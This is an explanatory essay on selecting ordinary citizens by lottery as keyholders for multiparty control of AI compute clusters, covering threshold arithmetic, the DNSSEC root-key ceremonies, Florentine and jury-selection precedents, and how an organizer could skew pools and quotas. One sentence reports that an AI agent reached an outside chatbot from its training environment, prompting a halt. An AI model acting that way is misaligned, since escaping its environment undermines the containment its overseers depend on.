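# Who Runs the Lottery When Citizens Are Chosen as AI Compute Keyholders

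## Keys to AI compute and the steps of a citizen lottery

Multiparty control of AI compute is a proposed safeguard under which no company, official or government could start the largest AI computations alone. Compute means processing power. It is most concentrated in clusters, which are thousands of specialized chips linked together in a data center, and developers use these to train and run the most capable AI models. Under multiparty control, several people, called keyholders, would each hold a cryptographic key, and a cluster would run a restricted job only after enough of them had approved it. The required number of approvals is called the threshold and is written k-of-n, meaning that k of the n keyholders must approve.

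Governments or companies could appoint the keyholders, but appointees may feel bound to the bodies they are supposed to check. One alternative is sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by lot. Citizens chosen this way in principle owe their seats to nobody, but a lottery still has an organizer, here called the selecting authority. It compiles the list of candidates, sets the rules of the draw and finds a substitute when someone declines. Each of those tasks gives it some influence over who becomes a keyholder.

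### What a compute key would do

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described multiparty control as one of several ways to enforce rules on AI through hardware. Parties would share control over a metaphorical "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and the riskiest uses of trained models, by casting digital "votes" and "vetoes". They called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

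Keyholders approve computing jobs with digital signatures. Each keyholder has a secret private key for signing and a matching public key that anyone can use to check that a signature is genuine. A developer submits a description of the job, and the keyholders who approve it sign that description. The chips check the signatures against stored public keys and start the job only if the required signatures are present. Sastry and colleagues pointed to multisignature protocols, in which several parties jointly authorize one action, and imagined chips that would run only after every party had signed. They suggested government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible keyholders, but did not list ordinary citizens.

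Keys to AI compute have a precedent in nuclear weapons. Security systems called permissive action links keep a weapon locked until more than one authorized person takes part in unlocking it, which lowers the risk that one mistaken or malicious person sets it off.

According to the same paper, dividing control of the switch among many people makes it harder for one actor to impose a danger on everyone else, but it also gives great power to each party with a veto. The paper notes that well-meant veto rights have blocked desirable projects before, including some that served the goals behind the vetoes. A threshold below unanimity eases this problem because no single person can then block a job. It also helps when a keyholder loses a key or falls ill. A group of keyholders could still block a job, however, and the body that picks the keyholders is an obvious candidate for assembling such a group.

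Keyholders also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the developer may have good commercial reasons to keep the details private. Sastry and colleagues suggested carefully limiting what keyholders see, and researching zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. The problem seems worse for lay keyholders, because they would depend heavily on whoever writes their briefing.

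Later work has varied who gives approval and what they approve. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes chips whose rules the participating parties would set and update together through a secure cryptographic mechanism, so that a key could authorize a change of rules as well as a single job. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed several such designs, including one in which chips would need operating licences approved by all or a majority of a defined set of governments. He found no prototype of any of them and rated the whole category speculative, his lowest grade of feasibility. The open questions he listed include what happens when a signatory does not respond and how to select the signatories.

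### Who holds the switch now

At OpenAI, a leading AI developer, the company's own executives decide whether frontier training runs continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, continues. The journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague would write a dissent looking for holes in the safety argument. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review it, and each could veto the run alone. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice at the time.

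As written, this is close to the version of multiparty control that requires unanimity, except that the company appoints everyone who holds a veto and the rule applies to people rather than chips.

OpenAI also decides internally when to stop a job. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The advisory group and the committee kept similar roles in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18, 2026, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. The same article reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September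 20 to October 1, after an agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment.

According to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), a system is under control only if some person can notice that something is badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what was done. That person must also stand to lose something by doing nothing. McKee also asks who outside an organization checks its decisions, and what they can do when they disagree. Citizen keyholders would be one such outside check, but a key only lets them stop the system. They would need others to provide the information and expertise to detect a problem.

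No published proposal appears to specify a citizen lottery for compute keyholders. In the closest proposals, randomly chosen citizens would instead help decide the values or rules that AI must follow. Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two-year terms and choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. AI companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyze the candidate constitutions and would probably play a central part in vetting the council's training materials. Frazier does not say who would run the draw. One Project's *How to Make AI* also calls for assemblies chosen by lottery to set the rules for what AI may do.

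The step from setting rules to holding keys may not be a small one. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, partly because that work can be slow and does not normally involve diagnosing an urgent technical incident. A keyholder's work is closer to handling such an incident, because she must decide on a particular computing job, perhaps within days, and much of the evidence will be technical. A defender of citizen keyholders could reply that experts would estimate the risk and the citizens would only decide whether to accept it. That seems a fair division of labor, provided the experts do not answer to the company or to the authority that selects the citizens.

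### The keyholders of the internet's root key

The closest working scheme protects the internet's address system. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers check that an answer is genuine. Every check depends on one key at the root of the system, so a forger with that key could undermine trust in the whole system.

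ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through a function called IANA. Outsiders called trusted community representatives help use it. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* provides for 14 cryptographic officers and 7 recovery key share holders. The officers attend signing ceremonies, and each keeps a key to a safe deposit box. The smart cards in the box help activate the device that stores the root key. The recovery holders keep smart cards that decrypt a backup after a catastrophe. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists half the officers at an eastern facility and half at a western one, with 12 people in reserve.

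*Signing the root in public* (APNIC Blog, 2025), by a serving representative, explains that the root-signing ceremony follows an M-of-N rule, the same idea as k-of-n. A quorum must be present, so nobody can act alone, but the work can go ahead when someone is missing. The representatives never handle the root key itself. ICANN staff do the signing from a script while the representatives check seals and serial numbers, and the public can watch on a livestream. Both facilities are in the United States, and the writer worries that government action there could keep representatives from reaching them.

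IANA staff choose these people from a pool of volunteers rather than by lottery. Volunteers send in statements of interest, and when a place falls vacant, staff compare the statements on file with a list of criteria: integrity, familiarity with the DNS, geographic and cultural diversity, and willingness to serve unpaid. The rules bar anyone from ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the organizations involved in managing the root. Candidates then go through a background check, which ICANN's human resources department helps with. IANA publishes the names and countries of those it selects, but keeps its discussions of candidates confidential unless both sides authorize disclosure. It may also dismiss an officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year, and it sets the schedule by which officers with more than five years of service retire. Four of the 21 current holders have served since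 2010.

So the organization that operates the lock also chooses who holds the keys, mostly in private. The scheme has run this way for more than fifteen years, which is some evidence that a selecting authority with wide discretion need not abuse it. But the root keyholders mainly witness a routine procedure that everyone hopes will go ahead. Compute keyholders would have to judge contested requests and sometimes refuse them, with a great deal of money at stake, so the selecting authority would be much more tempted to choose agreeable people.

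### Twelve keys and the steps of the draw

If 12 citizens hold keys to a cluster and a restricted job needs 8 approvals, any 5 of them can block it by refusing, because only 7 possible approvals remain. In general, when k of n keyholders must approve, the smallest group that can block has n − k + 1 members. Failing to respond has the same effect as refusing. If 4 keyholders are out of reach, all 8 of the others must agree, so each of them has the veto that the threshold was meant to avoid.

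Blocking takes fewer people than unlocking, so a fair draw is much more likely to select enough of the organizer's supporters to block than to unlock. Suppose a fifth of a large pool of candidates would side with the organizer whatever the facts, and every candidate has an equal chance of being drawn. The draw will then select at least 5 of them, enough to block, about 7% of the time, and at least 8, enough to unlock, about 0.06% of the time.

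Organizers of citizens' assemblies already run similar draws. Governments in Ireland, the Netherlands and elsewhere have used these assemblies to get policy proposals from ordinary people. A draw adapted to the twelve keys would go as follows.

1. The organizer starts from a register, such as an electoral roll or a population database. Its decision is which register to use, and people missing from that register have no chance at all.
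2. It picks names or addresses from the register at random and sends invitations. It decides how many to send, where, and how the letter describes the work.
3. Those who reply and meet the conditions form the volunteer pool. The organizer decides what the conditions are and who fails them. Such pools are usually highly self-selected in demographic and ideological terms, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out.
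4. To correct for that, the organizer sets quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given trait. It decides which traits count.
5. A selection algorithm turns the pool and the quotas into a random choice among the permitted groups of twelve. Different algorithms can meet the same quotas and still give the same volunteer different chances, so the choice of algorithm is a decision too.
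6. A random number, the seed, fixes the result. The organizer decides where the number comes from and when it becomes known.
7. The organizer contacts the twelve, confirms that they are eligible and asks whether they accept. For a role this sensitive it would probably add a security check, and it decides who passes.
8. Alternates replace those who decline or drop out. Because dropouts tend to come at the last minute, the organizer has to choose alternates before it knows who will leave. It also decides whether a problem calls for an alternate or for a fresh draw.
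9. Each of the twelve receives a key, and a technician enters the matching public keys into the hardware. Someone decides who generates the private keys, whether any copies exist, and who may later change the list of keys that the chips accept.

The ninth step has no counterpart in an ordinary assembly, and a failure there could make the other eight irrelevant. For example, if the organizer keeps a copy of eight private keys, even a fair draw achieves little.

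That possibility is the reason to distinguish the people who formally hold keys from those who hold power over the result. A real keyholder is anyone who, undetected and without another's consent, can change whether the restricted job runs. An honest citizen among the twelve is not one, because her approval counts only alongside seven others, and if hers is the fifth refusal, which blocks the job, it is on record with the other four. An organizer who secretly seats eight loyal people is a real keyholder, as is an engineer with a secret way around the signature check. An organizer who seats only five is a real keyholder for blocking jobs.

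Both conditions matter. An official who openly strikes a keyholder off the list may well change the outcome, but the other keyholders, the press or a court can respond. Dividing the steps among separate bodies makes the first condition harder to meet, because one body then needs another's cooperation. Publishing and auditing each step makes the second harder to meet.

Much of the organizer's influence would be worth having even though it wouldn't guarantee the result. In the example, a fifth of the pool sided with the organizer. If the organizer could double that share through its choices of register, invitation and eligibility rules, an entirely fair draw would seat a blocking group of five about 56% of the time, up from 7%. The chance of eight loyal keyholders would rise from 0.06% to nearly 6%.

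## The pool: who gets onto the list

A short formula gives the organizer's gain from shaping the pool. In the example of the twelve keys, let p be the share of the pool that favours the organizer's plan for a restricted job. If the draw is fair, the chance that at least 8 of the 12 keyholders favour the plan is

P(8 or more) = Σ C(12, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(12 − j), summed over j = 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

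C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of 12, and each term gives the chance of exactly j supporters. At p = 0.4, the term for exactly 8 is 495 × 0.4^8 × 0.6^4, or about 4.2%, and adding the other four terms gives a total of 5.7%.

| Share of the pool that favours the plan | Chance of 5 or more supporters (enough to block) | Chance of 8 or more supporters (enough to approve) |
|---|---|---|
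| 20% | 7.3% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 56.2% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| 60% | 94.3% | 43.8% |

The chance of drawing an approving panel rises much faster than the share of supporters in the pool. A pool with 60% support is nearly eight times as likely to produce one as a pool with 40%.

This formula, the binomial, treats each seat as a separate draw with the same chance p, which is nearly accurate when the pool is much larger than the panel. In a pool of 100 people, 40 of them supporters, the chance of 8 or more is 4.6% instead of 5.7%. The formula also assumes that there are no quotas, that everyone selected accepts, and that nobody changes their mind later. The last assumption is doubtful for people who will hear evidence and talk to each other, so the figures describe a panel on the day of the draw. The organizer can use these odds without knowing any individual's opinion, as long as it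 knows which kinds of people tend to agree with it.

### Choices before the draw

The Nordic countries have central population registers, so an organizer there can give every resident the same chance of an invitation. The United Kingdom and the United States have no such register, so organizers write to random households from postal lists. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) reports that these lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and people who don't speak English, among others. Combining two registers fills some of the gaps but doubles the chance of an invitation for anyone who appears on both. Under a 2013 jury plan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, which merges lists of voters and licensed drivers, staff look for duplicate entries and remove one of each pair.

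Eligibility rules narrow the list further. In European citizens' assemblies held in 2020 and 2021, the minimum age ranged from 15 to 18. Some organizers admitted every resident, while others admitted only people with voting rights. Several organizers excluded people with ties to public authorities or political parties. A lottery for compute keyholders would probably also exclude employees of AI companies, much as the rules for the internet's root key exclude staff of the organizations that manage the key.

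A rule that sounds reasonable can still bias the pool. Suppose the organizer excludes anyone who has campaigned publicly about AI, reasoning that keyholders should be open-minded. If that removes a third of the plan's opponents and none of its supporters, support in a pool that started at 40% rises to 50%, and the chance of drawing a panel that approves the plan rises from 5.7% to 19.4%.

The invitations can have the same effect. Usually only about 2% to 5% of the people invited to an assembly agree to take part, so a small difference in reply rates between groups changes the pool a lot. If 40% of recipients favour the plan, and 3% of those people reply compared with 2% of the rest, half of the volunteers will favour it. The wording of the letter could produce such a gap, for instance by presenting the job as a chance to help new technology along.

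The choice of addresses could also skew the pool. If half the population lives in districts where 60% of likely volunteers favour the plan, and the other half in districts where 20% do, letters spread evenly would produce a pool with 40% support. Sending three quarters of the letters to the friendlier districts would raise support to 50%. Organizers sometimes send extra letters to deprived areas because fewer people there reply, so uneven mailing does not prove bad intent.

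Some organizers leave recruitment to a polling firm. For assemblies in Ireland, France and Scotland, pollsters contacted people and filled the seats directly with those who fitted the required profile and agreed to serve. The order of the calls therefore partly decides who gets a seat, and hardly anything about the selection is random unless that order is. A firm that the organizer chooses and pays could favour some people simply by trying their numbers again.

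A short deadline favors people who already expected the letter. The Connecticut court asks people to return its juror form within ten days, but jury service is compulsory. When service is voluntary, the organizer could tell friendly groups in advance when the letters would arrive. An open call makes the pool even easier to skew. In the Polish city of Łódź, anyone who met the conditions could enter the lottery for an assembly, so an interest group could have urged all its members to sign up.

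Once the deadline has passed, the organizer knows who volunteered and can make much more precise changes. In a pool of 1,000 with 400 supporters, the organizer can reach 50% support by deleting 200 opponents or adding 200 supporters, and 60% by deleting 333 or adding 500. In general, raising the share from p to q requires deleting a fraction 1 − p/q of the pool or adding a fraction (q − p)/(1 − q). Deletions are also easier to explain, because an organizer can always find forms that are late or incomplete. Additions require people who are willing to serve, unless the organizer invents them. A large pool offers some protection against both methods because the organizer has to delete or add more people. In a pool of 100 with 40 supporters, adding 20 supporters is enough to reach 50%.

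### Drawing towns before people

In Germany and Italy, municipalities keep the population registers, and an organizer has to apply to each one for access. Because this is slow, organizers first choose a set of towns, then residents within them. Gölz and colleagues developed methods for the first step after talking to people who run such lotteries in Germany. For the German citizens' assembly on nutrition, the organizers wanted to send 20,000 letters, contact at most 80 municipalities and give every resident an equal chance of receiving one of the letters. Many towns were reluctant to let an organizer sample more than about 10% of their residents, for privacy reasons.

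Equal chances are possible under these limits if small towns are picked rarely but receive many letters when they are. Germany has about 84 million people, so 20,000 letters come to one for every 4,200 residents, and a town of 4,200 should receive one letter on average. If it would receive 100 letters when picked, the organizer must pick it with probability 1/100. In general, when the organizer sends ℓ letters, a town with a share π of the population should receive πℓ of them on average. If the town accepts at most u letters, the organizer must pick it with probability at least πℓ/u. Adding these minimum probabilities over all towns gives a lower limit on the number of towns the organizer must be ready to contact.

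Earlier organizers relaxed their targets for the number of letters and towns because they had no method that met every condition. Gölz and colleagues used data from the nutrition assembly to test three methods that do. Like the organizers, they divided the country into 42 groups by federal state and town size. All three methods worked in every group.

- *GreedyEqual* gives the selected towns in a group similar numbers of letters, as far as their limits allow. Under mild assumptions it needs at most two more towns than the smallest possible number.
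- *ColumnGeneration* sets a target number of letters for each town, which grows with the square root of its population, and searches for the lottery that comes closest to the targets. It met them almost perfectly in 35 of the 42 groups, but it depends on optimization software that is hard to explain to the public.
- *Buckets* sorts the towns by size into as many buckets as there are towns to contact, and draws one town from each. Larger towns have a better chance within their bucket, and every town knows beforehand how many letters it would get. The method struggled in 5 groups with very small towns.

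The third method looks best for choosing keyholders, because an outsider can follow it with little more than a list of towns and their populations.

Even so, giving everyone an equal chance before the towns are drawn does not guarantee a balanced pool afterwards. Suppose the selected towns are equally likely to produce a pool with 30% support or one with 50%. The average is still 40%, but the chance of 8 or more supporters on the panel rises from 5.7% to about 10%, because the 50% pool raises that chance by more than the 30% pool lowers it. With 80 towns, support in the pool would normally vary much less than this. If an organizer contacted only a handful of towns, the variation could be closer to the example, and if it could also choose the towns, it could pick those that produce the friendlier pool. The draw of towns therefore needs the same protection as the draw of keyholders.

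### The purses of Florence

In Renaissance Florence, a faction controlled the pool of a political lottery for decades. From 1328, the republic filled most of its offices by drawing candidates' names from pouches (Sintomer, 2010). Selection for the three highest offices had three steps, according to *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022). First, neighborhoods and guilds proposed citizens, and a commission of the current holders of the three offices and 80 prominent citizens chosen by the government voted on each name, a procedure called the scrutiny. Then officials put the approved names into separate bags for different offices, neighborhoods and groups of guilds. Finally, a notary drew names from the bags while the officeholders watched. If the man drawn was dead, too young or behind on his taxes, or had served too recently, the notary drew again.

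Terms lasted only two to four months. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, the Florentines kept the purses locked in a chest in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce and opened it in front of the city's highest officials. Some of the leather purses survive. *Florentine Renaissance Resources* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows purses from a draw in 1431 and a name slip for Zanobi Strozzi, who was then 19 and too young to serve.

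None of these precautions affected who passed the scrutiny, and governments began to exploit this well before the Medici took control. Officials called accoppiatori preselected candidates in some draws as early as the 1340s. From about 1387, the city drew some of its priors, who sat on the chief executive body, from a small special purse called the Borsellino, which held the names of men thought loyal to the group in power. Brown University finds a trace of this in the records, where the notary had to draw fewer names from the Borsellino than from the general purse before he found someone who could serve. Those in power could also gain by postponing a scrutiny, because the old names then stayed in use.

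In 1433 a government that included allies of the Albizzi family, drawn at random from the purses, banished the family's rival, Cosimo de' Medici, who headed a rich banking family. The next year's draws produced a government that included people close to the Medici. It summoned an assembly, which set up a special commission that recalled Cosimo and exiled Rinaldo degli Albizzi and some of his followers. A new scrutiny and new purses followed.

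The Medici kept Florence's lottery for public office. They seldom held office themselves, but during many of their years in power, officials called accoppiatori controlled which names the notary could draw. In Mexico's recent judicial lotteries, a committee likewise screened candidates before the draw.

Belloc and colleagues measured the effect using records of 34,546 draws from 1,159 bags between 1393 and 1479, which filled 10,375 terms of office. They combined these with a reconstruction of which families supported or opposed the Medici in 1426. Among families with a known allegiance, the two sides received roughly equal shares of draws and offices until the late 1420s. After that, the Medici side's share rose and its opponents' share fell sharply.

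They also tested whether a man's surname predicted how often his name came up. For 1393 to 1426, only four families of known allegiance stood out statistically, and some were on each side. For both 1427 to 1456 and 1457 to 1479, every family of known allegiance that came up unusually often belonged to the Medici network. In the later period, the families of known allegiance that came up unusually rarely all belonged to the opposition.

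The records show only whose names were drawn, so these results cannot fully separate bias in what the bags contained from bias in the drawing. Exile also explains part of the opponents' decline. But the reasons for rejection suggest that the contents of the bags had changed. Rejections of dead men fell sharply because the Medici had ordered entirely new bags. Rejections of men who were too young rose, partly because the regime added the names of people who could not yet serve, as a sign that they might one day join the elite.

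The Medici captured the system even as a count of the families in office would have made it look more open. By that count, power was no more concentrated than before, and 145 families that had held none of these offices between 1393 and 1426 held about a fifth of the seats over the next three decades. The republic had paid lenders from both factions about the same interest before the Medici took over, but afterwards it paid the Medici faction significantly more. Belloc and colleagues estimate that the Medici's political machine cost between 2.75% and 10.6% of the city's direct taxes in total, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

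### The missing jurors of Hartford

An organizer can also distort a pool without meaning to. In the early 1990s, the federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, chose jurors from a computer file of about 68,000 names, taken from the voter lists of 84 towns. Staff at Yale University's computer center drew names from the file at random, and the court mailed a questionnaire to each person drawn. In *United States v. Osorio*, trial judge Daly (1992) found that none of the 4,631 questionnaires had gone to a resident of Hartford or New Britain. These two cities, the largest in the area, had about a sixth of its population but nearly two thirds of its Black adults and more than two thirds of its Hispanic adults. In the resulting list of qualified jurors, 3.08% were Black and 0.77% Hispanic, compared with 6.34% and 5.07% of the voting-age population.

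The two cities were missing for different reasons. The court had received New Britain's list and passed it on, but nobody had entered the names into the computer. Hartford's roughly 5,500 names were in the file, and the person in charge of it testified that they were absent from the draw by chance. Daly called this explanation untenable because the probability was less than 1 in 10^174, and dismissed the indictment.

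The appeals judge Newman (1995) explained in *United States v. Jackman* that the real cause, discovered later, was a programming error that made the computer read the "d" in "Hartford" as a sign that the person was deceased, but nobody ever explained the missing names from New Britain.

The first repair also failed. The court built a corrected list, but the jury clerk kept using names from the old one and turned to the new one only when she ran short. For the trial of Gary Jackman, who was accused of bank robbery, she took 78 names from the old pool and 22 from the corrected one. The potential jurors included no Black people and only one Hispanic person, and the appeals court reversed his conviction. Newman found that this procedure systematically excluded people, whether or not anyone intended it.

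Kent County, Michigan, had a problem similar to Hartford's. NACM, an association of court managers, reports that in 2001 a software error there limited the draw to the top 25% of the master jury list. In both places, the random draw may have worked perfectly on the names it was given.

### What a published list would reveal

The Hartford error was discovered only after the defense got permission to examine the questionnaires. A public count of questionnaires by town would have exposed it much sooner. Given the number of Hartford names in the file, about 375 of the 4,631 questionnaires should have gone there. Even in the first 100, the chance that none would go to Hartford was about 1 in 4,600.

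Publishing the pool of a keyholder lottery would expose similar gaps and double entries. If the organizer froze the list before the draw, publication would also expose any later changes. Volunteers could also check that they are on the list. If an organizer quietly deleted 200 opponents, and each had a 1 in 20 chance of checking, the chance that none of them would notice is about 1 in 28,500. But a full list of names would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten future keyholders. The organizer could instead publish code numbers with each person's town and age group, and tell each volunteer their own number.

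Volunteers can see that their entry is missing, but they can't easily judge whether the organizer had a good reason to exclude them. People who never received a letter don't even know that they missed anything. To expose these distortions, the organizer would also have to publish details of the earlier stages: how many people the register covers in each area, where the letters went, the wording of the letters, how many people replied, and how many the organizer excluded under each rule. Checking that the people on the list exist takes a separate audit, because a fake entry can look plausible.

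Political opinions are harder to check because they don't appear on a register. A pool can match the population in age, sex and region and still contain far too many people who agree with the organizer. An independent body could survey the pool before the draw. With 400 honest answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, enough to detect a rise in support from 40% to 50%. But volunteers who want a key might hide their views. Volunteers may also differ from the public anyway, so the organizer could blame the difference on self-selection.

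## Quotas and the seats they reserve

If organizers of citizens' assemblies gave every volunteer the same chance of a seat, the panel would tend to differ from the public in the same ways the volunteers do. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a climate assembly with 100 seats. If 18% of the public is "not very concerned" about climate change but only 5% of the volunteers are, an equal draw would seat about 5 such people instead of 18. The organizer can prevent this with a quota, such as requiring that between 16 and 20 members come from this group.

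To set quotas, an organizer picks characteristics, such as age or region, and divides each into bands. Each band is a trait t with a lower bound ℓ(t) and an upper bound u(t). The rules permit a panel only if, for every trait,

ℓ(t) ≤ number of panel members with trait t ≤ u(t).

Each person in the pool belongs to one age band, one region and so on, so they count toward several quotas at once. If a quota's lower and upper bounds are equal, it reserves an exact number of seats.

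The organizer chooses the characteristics, the boundaries between bands, and how far apart the bounds of each quota are. It also decides whether opinions count as characteristics, and what to loosen if no group of volunteers meets every quota. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports on 86 real lotteries, mostly from organizations in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, in which organizers used 3 to 13 characteristics, divided into 9 to 66 bands. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, often with narrow bounds around the census percentages.

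### Three seats for four people

Keyholders will have to weigh technical evidence, so an organizer could reasonably reserve 3 of the 12 seats for people with a technical background. Suppose only 4 of the 200 people in the pool have one. If the draw treats those four alike, each has a 75% chance of a seat. The other 196 people compete for the remaining 9 seats, so each has a chance of about 4.6%. Without the quota, everyone would have had a 6% chance. Anyone who has seen the pool also knows before the draw that three of those four people will hold keys.

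A better selection algorithm can't fix this, because the selection probabilities of everyone with a trait add up to the average number of seats that group receives. If a quota reserves at least ℓ seats for the m people who share a trait, their average chance of selection is at least ℓ/m.

The quota matters most if the people it favors tend to agree with the organizer. Suppose all four technical volunteers would side with the organizer, perhaps because they hope to work in the AI industry, and so would a fifth of everyone else. The organizer then starts with three sure supporters and needs two more among the other nine keyholders to block a job. Its chance of being able to block is about 56%, compared with less than 10% if the same pool had no quota. Its chance of getting the eight supporters needed to approve a job would still be only about 2%.

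A volunteer's chance of a seat depends heavily on how the organizer defines the band. If a "technical background" includes any science or engineering degree, and 20 volunteers have one, each of them has a 15% chance and every other volunteer has a 5% chance.

Near-certain seats are common in real lotteries. De Azevedo and Gölz compared four selection algorithms on 47 of their cases, and under every algorithm the volunteer with the best chance was practically certain of a seat in at least half of the cases. This can happen without any bad intent from organizers. *Designing the Process of Random Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Gerwin, Szuca and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a single volunteer has only a primary education and the panel needs one such person, that volunteer is certain of a seat, while 200 graduates competing for 20 seats have a 10% chance each.

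### Balance and steering

Gerwin and colleagues accept these unequal chances because they think a panel's credibility depends on how closely it reflects society. Some evidence supports that view. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, cite experimental work in which the public saw even slightly less representative panels as less legitimate. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* also treats the organizer's control over representation as essential.

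Others doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool of volunteers. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) remarks that they only "supposedly" do so. Spada and Peixoto explain that quotas correct for traits the organizer can observe, but not for those it can't. People who dislike public meetings will mostly stay away, so a quota for older women will be filled by older women who enjoy meetings. The website Democracy Technologies also warns that someone could choose the criteria to influence the outcome.

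The doubters seem right, but quotas are still worth having because they rule out the worst draws, such as a panel with almost no women. That argument supports a few quotas on basic characteristics, but not 30 of them or three seats reserved for engineers.

Practitioners' guides mostly let organizers choose the quotas and recommend that they justify and publish their choices. FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, from a nonprofit that designs citizens' assemblies, recommends standard criteria such as gender, age, place and socioeconomic status, and advises adding others sparingly. Local politics can justify additions. An assembly in Mostar, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, reserved seats in proportion to the city's ethnic communities, and one in Northern Ireland in 2018 used a stand-in for religion. FIDE would let the authority that commissions an assembly run the lottery itself, with help from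 outside experts. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* advises organizers to publish the selection method.

In the Belgian region of Ostbelgien, a council of 24 former members of citizens' assemblies decides how large each new assembly will be, based partly on the criteria it needs. Former keyholders could likewise choose the quotas for their successors, though someone else would have to set them for the first group.

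### Opinions as traits

Scotland's climate assembly in 2020 used a quota for opinions. According to FIDE, the organizers asked volunteers about their attitude to climate change and allotted seats in proportion to the answers to the same question in a 2019 Scotland-wide study. They wanted to prevent criticism that climate activists had filled the panel. The UK's climate assembly also took volunteers' views into account. FIDE warns that such quotas can make the public suspect that someone is arranging the result in advance.

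People seem to care whether assembly members share their political views. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,727 people in two UK surveys which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, a shared political party mattered most. For a climate assembly, when profiles showed both party and concern about the climate, each mattered more than any demographic trait.

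The same researchers tested whether ordinary quotas would indirectly balance opinions. They treated 1,151 respondents as a pool, drew 250 panels of 40 under each set of quotas, and measured how far each panel's views on climate differed from the pool's. With no quotas, about 3.8 of the 40 seats, on average, would have had to go to people with different views for the panel to match the pool. Quotas on seven demographic characteristics left that figure at 3.8, and adding a quota on party lowered it only to 3.6. A direct quota on climate concern lowered it to 1.4.

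This test measured how much panels differed from the pool by chance, not whether quotas correct a skewed pool. But quotas that track an opinion so loosely are also unlikely to correct much of a skew in that opinion. An organizer that raised support for its plan from 40% to 50% of the pool could then meet every demographic quota and keep most of its advantage.

An opinion quota would remove that advantage, but for keyholders it could also settle the vote. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of the public favors a particular computing job and 60% opposes it. Supporters' proportional share of the 12 seats is 4.8, so the organizer sets a target of 5 and allows one seat either way. The panel then has between 4 and 6 supporters and at least 6 opponents, which is more than the 5 needed to block. Unless some opponents change their minds, the panel will reject the job no matter who is drawn. If the survey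 had found 70% support, the same method would have given supporters between 7 and 9 seats, and approval would have been quite likely.

Whoever words the survey question would thus have much of the power that the lottery was supposed to take away. A broader question, such as how worried people are about AI, would be safer because it would keep enthusiasts or opponents from filling the panel and wouldn't fix the number of votes for a particular job. It would still require honest answers from volunteers and a recent survey, since opinions about AI may change quickly.

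### Fixing the numbers in advance

An organizer that sets quotas after registration closes can search the pool for traits that only its allies have. If an ally is the only volunteer from some district, reserving one seat for that district guarantees her a key. Five such quotas would seat a blocking group. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes a process that prevents this, in which organizers commit to the panel size, the characteristics and the quota bands before they send any invitations.

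Even if quotas are published early, the organizer would probably know that few technical people volunteer, and it could encourage the ones it favors to apply. Spada and Peixoto point out that outsiders can also exploit published criteria, because people with rare combinations of traits have a better chance of being selected. The organizer could seal the quotas until registration closes, but it would still know them and could tell its friends. Since the organizer is the main worry, early publication looks like the better choice.

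Census figures can fix the number of seats for each trait. Kalayci and colleagues used a simple method to set quotas from shares of their pool, and it would work equally well with census shares:

1. Multiply each band's share by the number of seats.
2. Round the results down.
3. Give any leftover seats to the bands with the largest remainders.
4. Allow one seat more or fewer in each band.

If 5% of adults have a technical background, their proportional share of 12 seats is 0.6, which this method turns into a target of one. The organizer would have no basis for reserving three seats. If it reserved exactly one, each of the four technical volunteers would have a 25% chance of getting it.

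The organizer might answer that it reserves those seats for expertise rather than balance, but then it should have to find more candidates. For example, a rule could require at least ten volunteers for each reserved seat. Three seats would then need 30 technical volunteers, and none of them would have much more than a 10% chance of being chosen if the draw treated them alike. The organizer would have to send more letters until it had enough volunteers, or give up the quota.

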